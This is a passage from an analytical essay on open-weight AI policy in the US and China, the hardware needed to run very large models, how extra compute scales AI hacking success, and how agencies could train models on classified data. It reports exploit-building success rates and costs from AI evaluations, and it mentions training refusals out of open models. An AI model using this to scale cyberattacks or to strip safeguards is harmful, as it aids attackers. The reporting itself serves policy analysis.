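So far, registration hasn't stopped releases. On 22 October, a social-media account run by China's state broadcaster wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). The broadcaster had reason to reassure the industry, so the better evidence is that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the strongest open-weight model, on 4 November.

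The ministries do not appear to have adopted the draft. The comment period ended on 15 November, and on 1 December the Korean law firm Yulchon still described the catalogue changes as a draft whose final scope was undecided, in *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026). ChinaTalk notes that because public technology is exempt, companies have a reason to rush out models that exceed the thresholds before the rule is final.

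If the ministries adopt the rule in this form, it will probably slow releases very little at first. It matters mainly because of what the ministry could do later with advance notice of every covered release and a legal power to refuse a licence. Previously, the ministry had to summon companies to a meeting. The ministry says it will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. Officials could use that to hold back each leading model until foreign companies had passed it, which would lengthen the lag without ending open releases.

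### The debate in Washington

American politicians have argued mostly about whether to keep Chinese models out. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning AI imports from China and AI exports to it, including open models, Just Security reported. The launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the idea, this time as targeted bans. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, said American policy that summer suffered from "whiplash" because the administration had switched between controls and openness within weeks.

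A commentary posted by CNAS (2026) in August argues for restricting Chinese models. It cites tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. It also argues that Chinese developers rely on smuggled chips and distillation, that China's armed forces use the models, and that the models are displacing American open-source developers. The point about refusals is weaker than it looks, because users can also train the refusals out of American open-weight models. The displacement argument supports helping American developers at least as much as it supports banning their competitors.

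Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the opposition to restrictions. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter posted by Microsoft (2026), argues that America's leadership will depend more on a strong, open ecosystem that reaches every sector than on any one frontier model. According to CEPA, the letter rejects a ban and distinguishes distillation, which it says every major laboratory uses, from unlawful copying, for which it wants narrower legal and commercial remedies. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Palantir, which sells data software to governments, also signed. OpenAI added its name within days.

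Anthropic declined to sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this was because a sufficiently capable model could help someone use public information to make biological weapons, according to *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Each company's position suits its business, since Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of businesses run their own models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But Amodei's objection concerns a harm that a company can't undo by withdrawing the model, and the published parts of the letter contain no answer to it.

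The administration largely sided with Huang. On 4 August it showed AI companies its framework for testing models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models would be exempt. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the voluntary review covers closed American models that show state-of-the-art hacking ability on benchmarks, and that open-weight models might be reviewed later if their abilities jumped.

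Exempting open-weight models is odd, since nobody can withdraw them after release. The exemption is defensible only while these models trail closed ones by months, because officials who have tested the closed models already know roughly what the open ones will be able to do. It would stop being defensible if an open-weight developer reached a dangerous capability first.

In November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy had always been "strong support" for open-weight models. The congressional report urged the government to help build American ones. Its case studies show why a ban on Chinese models would hurt American companies. American closed models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, Airbnb told the investigators that they offer "limited flexibility", and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on the Chinese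 model Kimi K2.5. Uren finds the report vague on specific security risks and thinks its economic argument is stronger. Reuters reported that officials were still weighing tougher action against Chinese models in November.

### Could American law forbid publication?

The June order against Anthropic would be the nearest precedent if the US government wanted to stop an American company from publishing weights. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order: a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets it require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before claimed that giving someone access to a hosted model was an export. Publishing weights is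 closer to an ordinary export, since the file itself leaves the country.

American export rules don't cover software that is already public, though, so the department would have to learn of a planned release and send its letter before the weights were published. It also couldn't expect Moonshot to obey such a letter.

Stopping developers from publishing weights may violate the First Amendment, because publishing them may be protected speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required an export licence before he could publish the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The free-speech argument is harder to make for weights than for source code, because people can read source code but mostly just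 run weights. But researchers do study weights, and a developer who releases them is sharing the results of its work.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question open but argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections anyway. American courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance. In 1965, the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves and bear the burden of proof there. The June order included none of these safeguards. According to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, it came in an unpublished letter and never appeared in the Federal Register, where the government prints its rules. A court might still uphold a ban on weights that could help someone build a biological weapon, but a broad licensing rule would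 face a serious challenge.

### Companies change course on their own

Companies can also stop publishing weights without a government order. Meta published its Llama models for years but kept the weights of Muse Spark private when it released the model in April 2026. In August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. Alibaba sells access to Qwen4-Max only through its API. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a while after announcing it. Amazon moved in the other direction by publishing the weights of Ergo, the best American open-weight model on Raschka's December index.

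These companies publish weights for commercial reasons that may not last. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies won trust, users and recognition by being open, but gave up revenue. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares their strategy with Huawei's in telecommunications, in that they give the weights away, sell the products around them, and profit from customers' dependence. The congressional report calls this a deliberate strategy of the Chinese government. It can also make ordinary business sense, but more for followers than for leaders. A company with the second-best model gains attention by giving it away, but if it took the lead, it could charge for access as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

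Open-weight developers may run out of money before the policy changes. They pay for the training run, but any hosting company can then offer the same model for less. Start-ups therefore depend on investors who expect another source of income, and each generation of models costs more than the last. Alibaba is planning models with 5 to 10 trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). If investors grew impatient, independent developers such as Moonshot would probably start charging for their best models or fall behind.

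Amazon and Nvidia have steadier reasons to support open weights, because they earn money from computing and chips whichever model a customer runs. Their support could keep American releases coming even if Chinese ones stopped, but those models might not be near the frontier, since a free model that is just good enough for customers' needs also increases demand for chips.

### Why one state can't lower the floor

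The public floor is the highest of several scores:

floor = max(best American, best Chinese, best from anywhere else),

counting only models whose weights are public. Restrictions in one country remove future entries from one term, so they can slow the floor's next rise but can't lower it.

Raschka's December figures give a rough idea of how much difference stopping publication would make. The best open-weight model was Chinese, so it would still have been available if the United States had stopped its own companies from publishing. If Chinese companies had never published models that good, the best open-weight model would have been Amazon's Ergo, about three months further behind the frontier.

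That estimate may be too low, because American developers also learn from Chinese releases and sometimes build on them. Chinese restrictions might instead draw new publishers into the market. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) argued in July that the United States should respond to Chinese limits by spreading its own technology as widely as possible.

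The order against Anthropic's closed models showed how quickly others can exploit one government's restriction. Lawfare describes three responses: Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as available across borders, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free of export-control risk. (CAISI, however, dates the GLM-5.2 release to 16 June, four days after the order.) Lawfare says none of this was coincidence. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 long before the order, which can have influenced only the timing and advertising of the release. Still, withdrawing a model can create customers for anyone who has a substitute ready.

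A US ban on Chinese models would do even less to limit the capability that is publicly available. American companies would lose cheap tools, while everyone else, including foreign intelligence services, could still download them.

### What joint restraint would change

If the United States and China both stopped their companies from publishing near-frontier weights, the floor would depend on developers elsewhere and on people improving weights already published. The table again starts from an 8-point margin on Epoch AI's index and a closed frontier that rises by 14 points a year. It shows the margin, and how long the frontier takes to rise by that much, for different rates of public progress.

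| Public models improve at | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| The frontier's full speed | 8 points (7 months) | 8 points (7 months) |
| Half that speed | 15 points (13 months) | 22 points (19 months) |
| No speed at all | 22 points (19 months) | 36 points (31 months) |

The last row is unrealistic. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2's underlying model further, and anyone with the published weights and enough chips can try something similar. Developers in other countries would also have a larger market to themselves. At the G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned Trump about relying on American AI if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight. That argument would be stronger if two governments cut off supply together. But few developers outside the United States and China are close to the frontier, so half speed seems more likely than full speed.

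The two governments share a reason to try. China's Commerce Ministry justifies its draft partly by the danger that non-state groups could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and says it wants to work with other countries on the risks of the technology spreading. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make nearly the same argument from the American side. An agreement to withhold only models that pass an agreed test for biological or hacking ability would not affect most open releases, and would be easier to defend in an American court than a general ban.

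The American and Chinese governments would each have to trust the other to stop its own companies from publishing. Publication would be easy to detect, because a public release is useful only if people can find it. Disputes would more likely be about which models count as dangerous and about models released just below a threshold. China would also give up more, since its companies publish the strongest open-weight models and use them to win foreign customers, while America's leading companies already sell closed ones.

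Joint restraint would help each state keep its lead over terrorist groups, small states and the public for longer. It would do much less to hide one superpower's capability from the other, because both would still have their own closed models and spies.

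## Does holding the same weights give everyone the same capability?

Two governments that download the same open-weight model will get much the same results from it on a short task. Their results diverge when a job takes millions of tokens, thousands of attempts or data that doesn't come with the model. Only people with the right hardware can run the largest models at all, and some have thousands of times more of it than others.

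### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Models like this run on accelerators, chips designed for huge numbers of multiplications, and the weights have to fit in the accelerators' fast memory. At one byte per weight, they would take up 2.8 terabytes. Ten accelerators with 288 gigabytes each could hold them, with almost no memory left for the computation itself.

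The real file is smaller because it stores most weights in four bits (half a byte) each. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the download, gives the format as MXFP4, which also adds a scaling factor for each small group of weights. At half a byte each, the weights would take 1.4 terabytes. The cloud company Hyperstack reports in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) that the files it downloaded took 1.56 terabytes. The scaling factors account for some of the difference. Moonshot also left several parts of the model in a more precise format, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Rounding weights to four bits can make a model worse, so Moonshot imitated the rounding during the later stages of training to let the weights adapt.

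Six of the 288-gigabyte accelerators could hold the real file, but engineers use eight because software can divide each of Kimi K3's layers evenly only among 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 accelerators. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which make up one standard server, have about 2.3 terabytes of memory together, leaving roughly a third for users' text and intermediate results. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, describes Kimi K3 as barely fitting in such a server.

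Kimi K3 needs so much memory because it is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through every weight. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes what happens in one of these layers:

1. A small network called the router scores each of the 896 experts for the current token.
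2. The software picks the 16 experts with the highest scores and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.
3. Each chosen expert processes a compressed version of the token's data.
4. The software adds up the experts' results according to their shares, along with the results of two shared experts that process every token.

If x is the token's data, fₑ(x) is the result from expert e, and aₑ is that expert's share, the 16 chosen experts together contribute

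Σ aₑ · fₑ(x), summed over the chosen experts.

Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights, or 3.7 per cent, to process any one token, so it does about as much arithmetic per token as a model with 104 billion weights. But the router may pick different experts for the next token, so the accelerators have to keep all the weights in memory. This favours large operators, because a company with thousands of users can spread the cost of the memory among them, while a ministry with ten analysts has to pay for the same memory and leaves most of the machine idle.

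The table shows how many accelerators one copy of Kimi K3 needs and how many of each layer's 896 experts each accelerator holds.

| Accelerator | Number for one copy | Experts per layer on each |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | 112 |
| Nvidia B200 | 16 | 56 |
| Nvidia H100 (80 GB) | 32 | 28 |

The H100 row comes from Hyperstack's own test. Hyperstack ran the model with SGLang, one of the programs Moonshot recommends, whose guide covers the H100. The official recipe for vLLM, another recommended program, doesn't list that chip. The test used four rented servers, which together cost $64 an hour, and the model was ready eleven minutes after the software started. Renting them for a year at that price would cost about $560,000, which almost any government could afford.

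Logs from Hyperstack, which sells this service, show that the cluster had room left for only about 140,000 tokens of text, shared among all its users, while Kimi K3 can read a million at once. One long programming or hacking task could use up those 140,000 tokens. Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more accelerators for serving customers.

### More reasoning on each problem

The first way to get more from the same weights is to let the model work longer. Longer reasoning and retries after failures both use more tokens, so whoever runs the model sets a budget. Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers, and users can choose low, high or maximum effort.

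AISI and the security company Irregular argue in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. On AISI's short hacking tasks, success rose steadily with the budget. Models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On public software-engineering tests, raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved results by about 25 per cent. The Decoder reports a gain of about 22 per cent on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions.

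AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates the length of hacking task they can complete. Without the limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a result, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. In AISI's simulated network attacks, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more tokens.

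Extra tokens help a model that is making progress, but they can't supply a skill it lacks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a substantially bigger budget brought only a negligible improvement for an anonymous "Model E" on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, even though the model had used its whole original budget on about 81 per cent of the tasks it failed. GLM-5.2 likewise stalled partway through AISI's simulated attack with the same budget that took Claude Opus 4.6 further.

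Almost anyone can also afford to run a model on a single problem. At the developers' advertised prices, one 100-million-token run cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the software-engineering results are typical, a rich state that spends ten times as much on a problem raises its success rate by only about a quarter. But the extra successes are probably on the hardest problems, which may be the ones an intelligence agency cares about most.

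### More copies at once

The other way to use more computing power is to run many copies of a model and keep whatever works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Anthropic reports that in its tests on Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 built working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, using flaws it had found in the browser's JavaScript engine. On the same task, Mythos Preview built 181. *Failure got cheap*, a personal blog post by lucavauda, gives Mythos Preview's success rate as 72.4 per cent, which matches 181 successes in 250 attempts. If Opus 4.6 also had 250 attempts, its success rate was 0.8 per cent, and it would need about 290 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of at least one working attack, compared with two for Mythos Preview.

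An attacker with enough chips could therefore partly make up for a weaker model. Checking whether an attack worked is also easy, so nobody has to read through hundreds of failed attempts.

But attempts aren't really independent. In a later test, Anthropic gave three Claude models 50 tries at each of 18 known flaws, first asking them only to trigger the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 did so on just one. A state that needs a particular attack to work on a particular day would still want the better model. Running more copies of a weaker model also wouldn't help if it has no chance against a particular flaw.

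Running many copies of a model is most useful for searching. lucavauda describes how 1,000 attempts, costing less than $20,000 in total, found a bug that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the security company AISLE reports giving small open-weight models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight models detected the main flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and one with 5.1 billion active weights worked out most of the 27-year-old bug. AISLE sells its own system for finding flaws, so it has a reason to play down the importance of the model. Its test also skipped the search, because AISLE had already picked out the right code. A user with many chips can instead run a small model over every file in a program, but will then have to sort through its false alarms.

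Epoch AI's study put the cost of each working Firefox attack at about $1,000. A criminal gang could easily afford one, but ten thousand would cost about $10 million. A large intelligence service could easily pay that and a small one could perhaps pay it once, but most gangs couldn't.

The chips may be harder to get than the money. Suppose one eight-accelerator server can run 20 long tasks at once and each task takes 48 hours, the limit Epoch AI set for its attempts. The table shows how long 10,000 attempts would take.

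| Accelerators | Copies at once | Time for 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 1,000 days |
| 160 | 400 | 50 days |
| 4,000 | 10,000 | 2 days |

The figure of 20 tasks is an assumption. The true number depends on the model and on how much text each task involves, but the effect of scale doesn't depend on it. All three owners could finish the same work eventually, but the one with a single server would need almost three years. That delay may not matter to someone looking for an old flaw that nobody else is looking for, but it would be too long for someone trying to exploit published repairs before a browser's next weekly update.

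Scale matters less when one success is enough. A single attack on a popular browser may work against millions of people, so finding more attacks on the same version adds little. Scale matters a great deal when every target is different, as with thousands of companies that each run their own unusual software, or when a state wants to translate and sort a whole country's intercepted messages. It also matters in AI research, where copies of a model can act as extra researchers, though they will need more chips for their experiments.

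### Who has the chips

The United States has far more chips than any other country. *Two Loops* (Luong, March 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, compares American and Chinese spending on data centres and equipment. It cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion. Bank of America put China's total much higher, at $98 billion. American spending was therefore about 3.6 to nine times China's, depending on which estimate is right.

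Bloomberg expected Chinese spending to stay flat in 2026 and the four American companies to spend more than $400 billion. But after first-quarter results, the American companies' plans came to about $725 billion, according to Tom's Hardware.

Spending is only a rough measure of the capability a state can get from a public model, because the money also pays for ordinary cloud services and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. The American chips belong to companies that use them to serve customers and train models, so a government that wanted to run thousands of copies of a model would have to buy time on those chips or commandeer them. China's government could probably direct its companies more easily, but they have less computing power. The roughly 20,000 Nvidia chips that Moonshot reportedly uses would make 2,500 eight-accelerator servers if every chip had as much memory as a B300.

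A country with ten times as many chips as its rival can run ten times as many copies of a model, but it gets ten times as much done only when the work splits into many separate jobs, each worth doing on its own. In AISI's software results, a tenfold larger budget gives about a quarter more successes on a fixed set of tasks.

Smaller states are much better off with open weights than without them. Bulgaria's Discoverer supercomputing centre has instructions for running Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April, on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. A compressed version of the model takes up about 640 of the server's 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*.

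South Korea is also paying for models of its own. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model built for the government's "sovereign AI" programme, with 688 billion weights, 33 billion of them active for each token. No foreign company can withdraw this model, but it has a quarter as many weights as Kimi K3.

Countries like Bulgaria can afford to run one copy of a strong model but not a thousand. Open weights therefore narrow Bulgaria's gap with the United States much more for one-off tasks than for work done every day.

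### What the file leaves out

A developer doesn't always publish the most capable model it could have made. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training before release to limit malicious use. The published model solved 81 per cent of the problems on a hard test of building attacks, while a version without the restriction solved 90.5 per cent. A downloader could try to close that gap by fine-tuning the model, but would need suitable data and chips. Moonshot's staff, or a government that could give Moonshot orders, would not need to do this.

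The weights file also leaves out the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, passes it files and controls when it tries again. Cloutier and colleagues think the harness explains why Claude Opus 4.5 was better to work with than GPT-5.2, which had scored higher on their tests. Moonshot's results suggest the harness matters less on benchmarks. Kimi K3 scored 67.5 per cent on the programming test DeepSWE with Moonshot's harness and 67.3 per cent with a simpler public one. On one of Moonshot's in-house tests, it did slightly better with Anthropic's harness than with Moonshot's own.

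Skilled engineers can also make the same weights run faster. On 16 of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators, vLLM's developers got Kimi K3 to produce 118 tokens a second for one user. They raised the speed to 370 tokens a second on the same chips by adding a small helper model that guesses the next several tokens, which Kimi K3 checks all at once. They also published the helper model, so this advantage lasted only until the software was released.

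Experience from wide use is harder to copy. In *Two Loops*, Luong argues that it gives China two advantages. The first comes from software, where companies publish models, other developers adapt them, and the best adaptations help improve the next generation of models. DeepSeek, for example, claims that the 32-billion-weight Qwen model it distilled from R1 beat OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, adapted another Qwen model to write video captions, and the result was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025.

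This first loop helps China less than it seems to, because most of its results are public and an American or Indian company can download the same adaptations. A developer that releases its weights also learns less about how people use its model than one that runs the model itself, since downloaded copies send no usage data back. OpenAI and Anthropic can see what users ask their models to do and where the models fail.

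The second loop is physical: factories, warehouses and robots that use AI produce data that isn't on the internet, and their owners can train the next model on it. Luong gives the example of a factory in Guangdong where cameras and AI improved quality inspection. Repair rates fell by 20 per cent, and the factory saved more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year. Chinese companies can now record qualifying data as an asset in their accounts, and Luong writes that China was the first country to set national standards for this.

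Two countries with identical weights could develop different capabilities in this way, because the one with more factories using the model would collect more data to improve it. American chip controls do little to prevent this, since an inspection model is small enough to train on modest hardware. Luong thinks Washington may be guarding the wrong part of the competition.

Luong shows that China has the ingredients for the second loop but doesn't measure the loop itself. A saving of $140,000 at one factory is evidence that the factory uses AI well, but not that its data made any model better than a foreign one. Luong also lists obstacles. China's data laws limit what its large apps can share with AI developers, censors keep deleting web pages, and Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie complained in 2025 that the country's good data was "fragmented and scattered". The claim would be stronger if somebody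 showed that a model trained on Chinese factory data outperformed others in factories elsewhere.

The two kinds of experience also serve different purposes. Data from a factory in Guangdong may help a robot on another assembly line, but it won't help an intelligence service break into a network.

### Falling prices, smaller models and rented chips

People who think secrecy is pointless could reply that differences in computing power won't last, because prices keep falling. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a third less than it charged for Kimi K3 three months earlier. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 cost about a quarter as much as GPT-5.2 and scored the same on Artificial Analysis's index.

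Lower prices matter most for jobs of a fixed size. If one working attack costs $1,000 today and $100 next year, many more people will be able to afford it, and a rich state will gain nothing from being able to afford a hundred. But when two sides compete, both buy more. If the price falls tenfold, an attacker can go from a thousand copies to ten thousand, and a defender can go from ten thousand to a hundred thousand and still have ten times as many.

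Compression also lowers the cost. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a volunteer-made version of Moonshot's release, stores the experts at about 2.5 bits per weight. Its publisher says it fits on a single server with eight H200s, the kind that Discoverer describes. NVIDIA's deployment guide, *Kimi-K3*, uses 32 of those chips for the standard version. Moonshot's published benchmark scores are for its own four-bit version, so they don't show how much ability the 2.5-bit version retains.

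Smaller models are a stronger objection, because they often match the large models of a year or so before. Cloutier and colleagues note that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 came close to GPT-4o, the leading closed model, with 72 billion weights, about a sixth as many as Meta's largest Llama 3.1. Luong cites a paper in which Nvidia researchers argue that small models can do most of the routine steps in an agent's work at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of a frontier model. Someone with one ordinary server can therefore do much of what only the largest companies could do a year or two ago.

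A small model may already be good enough for fraud, translation or finding simple flaws. But for the hardest tasks, a state that can run only small models is further behind the frontier than the usual estimates suggest, because those estimates assume that everyone can run the best open-weight model.

Renting removes much of the remaining barrier. Anyone can open an account with Hyperstack and rent a cluster of 32 chips, which would cost about $3,000 for a weekend. Customers can also pay per token to use a model on hardware that someone else manages. Fireworks, an American company that runs open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues, about twice as many as OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March.

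Rented chips come with conditions, however. Hyperstack's price was for spare capacity, which the company can take back when other customers need it. Moonshot's licence requires companies with sales above $20 million a year to sign an agreement before selling Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service. Governments can also order a provider to drop its foreign customers, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June. A state that lost access this way would still have the weights, but it would need to find other machines at short notice.

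Renting chips suits a business or a criminal much better than an intelligence service. The provider knows who is paying, how much they are using and when, and it may be able to read what passes through its machines. An agency that rented foreign chips to search a rival's software for flaws would have to trust the owner not to look at the results.

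## What does training on classified data add?

Two states with the same weights and number of chips can still differ in what they know. Intelligence agencies hold intercepted messages, satellite pictures and informants' reports, and weapons laboratories hold measurements from nuclear tests. Developers of public models can't train on any of this unless it leaks. An agency can let a model look up such material while it answers, fine-tune the model on chosen examples, continue its pre-training on whole archives, or use reinforcement learning on tasks whose correct answers are secret. The US government has mostly used the first method, which, unlike the others, leaves the weights unchanged.

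### Looking documents up

Engineers call the first method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, describes how companies such as Ask Sage and Unstructured set it up for American agencies. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Software splits the agency's documents into passages. A small embedding model, like the one Barbero and colleagues used to compare texts, turns each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.
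2. When an analyst asks a question, the embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers too.
3. The software compares the question with every passage the analyst may read and picks the closest ones.
4. It pastes those passages into the language model's input along with the question, and the model writes an answer.

If q is the question's list and d is a passage's list, a common measure of closeness is

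similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common.

In German's example, an analyst who covers Iraq asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. The software finds recent classified reports in a library reserved for her work, and a commercial model on secure servers uses them to answer. If she asks about spies in China, she gets nothing, because her library has no such reports and the model wasn't trained on any. Agencies often set these systems to delete the questions and answers when each session ends.

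The drawback is that the model reads only what the search finds. Suppose an agency has ten million reports of 1,000 tokens each, or ten billion tokens. Kimi K3 can read a million tokens at once, one ten-thousandth of that archive. A search will probably find a report that names a particular ship, but it may miss a pattern spread over thousands of reports that look unimportant individually.

### Changing the weights

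To fine-tune a model, an agency collects examples of good work, such as questions with ideal answers or raw reports with finished summaries, and trains the model to imitate them. People with security clearances have to write or check these examples. A few thousand can teach a model a house style, a set of abbreviations or a habit of answering questions it used to refuse.

Engineers can do this without touching the original weights. In a method called low-rank adaptation, they freeze each large table of weights, W, and train two much thinner tables, A and B, so that the model runs on

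W + AB.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000, less than 1 per cent as many. An agency could download a public model, keep it on ordinary servers and restrict access to only the small add-on it trained on classified data.

Continued pre-training uses the same procedure as the original training run, with the agency's archive as the text. Nobody has to write questions or answers, so an agency can use material that no analyst has sorted. Continued pre-training needs far more text and computing power than fine-tuning. The model may lose some of its other skills, so engineers usually mix in ordinary text. Afterwards they have to repeat some of the training that followed the original run, because a model that is good at continuing an intelligence report may not be good at answering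 questions about one.

Reinforcement learning needs known results to check a model's answers against, and these are scarcer than documents. An agency might ask a model to identify vehicles in old satellite pictures and reward it when its answer matches what informants later confirmed. A weapons laboratory might reward a model for writing simulation code that reproduces the measurements from a past nuclear test. The model could then learn a skill that outsiders couldn't teach it, because they don't have the answers. But there are few such tasks. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, while DeepSeek trained R1 on 26,000 mathematics problems and tens of thousands of other tasks. The comparison is rough, because one test can yield many measurements.

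| Method | What changes in the model | What the agency needs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Nothing | A searchable library with access rules |
| Fine-tuning | Style, habits and some facts | Thousands of examples from cleared staff |
| Continued pre-training | Broad familiarity with the archive | A very large archive and many chips |
| Reinforcement learning | Skill at the graded tasks | Many tasks with known results, and a grader |

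### What the United States has done

According to German, commercial models reached American classified networks through a 2024 deal in which Palantir and Amazon Web Services hosted Anthropic's Claude. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to combat, and these prototypes became the basis of the tools now on classified networks.

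In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on those networks. The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers two kinds of network. Impact Level 6 is for secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a semi-official term, refers to networks with even more sensitive data. At the time of the announcement, some of the companies hadn't settled their terms, and Reflection hadn't released a model.

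Until 2026 these models could read classified documents but not learn from them. Early that year the Pentagon was discussing a change, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* report that quoted a defence official. Companies such as OpenAI or xAI would train military versions of their models in data centres approved for secret work. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials would first test how well the models did with unclassified material such as commercial satellite pictures. Earlier contracts for training on military data had covered only older image-recognition models.

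The two most relevant National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) projects involve computer systems where AI models can be used with classified data. Los Alamos has had the weights of OpenAI's o3 on an isolated supercomputer since 2025. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service, built with Amazon Web Services, for data up to Secret/Restricted Data, the category that includes "born secret" nuclear information. A laboratory that wanted to train a model on old test results would need something like both systems.

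Defense Llama is the best-known American attempt to tune an open model for soldiers. Scale AI announced it in November 2024, shortly after Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies. Scale trained Llama 3 further on military doctrine, the international law of armed conflict and Pentagon policy. Much of that material is public, so Defense Llama is better evidence of what a model gains from learning military vocabulary and habits than of what it gains from learning secrets. Scale published no test showing how much the extra training improved the model.

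Some of the tuning the Pentagon wants would change a model's behaviour without adding knowledge. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* describes a contract document that called for specialised OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both said this was an early draft and that the final contract doesn't contain the phrase. A ministry that runs an open-weight model could make this change itself, without negotiating with anyone.

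### Working with a worse setup

Most military staff use AI on unclassified systems. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million staff were using its GenAI.mil platform, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'*. ChatGPT joined the platform at the end of August. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that this followed months of security testing.

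*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one anonymous official's estimate that a personal Claude subscription at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official, who uses GenAI.mil, couldn't build agents on it or connect it to an inbox. The War Department had said in May that staff had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there, so either access varies widely or the department counts very simple tools as agents.

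The official's complaint was about software and permissions, which training on classified data would not fix. An agency might gain more from connecting an ordinary model to its staff's files and tools than from spending a year training a special one.

### Models that remember secrets

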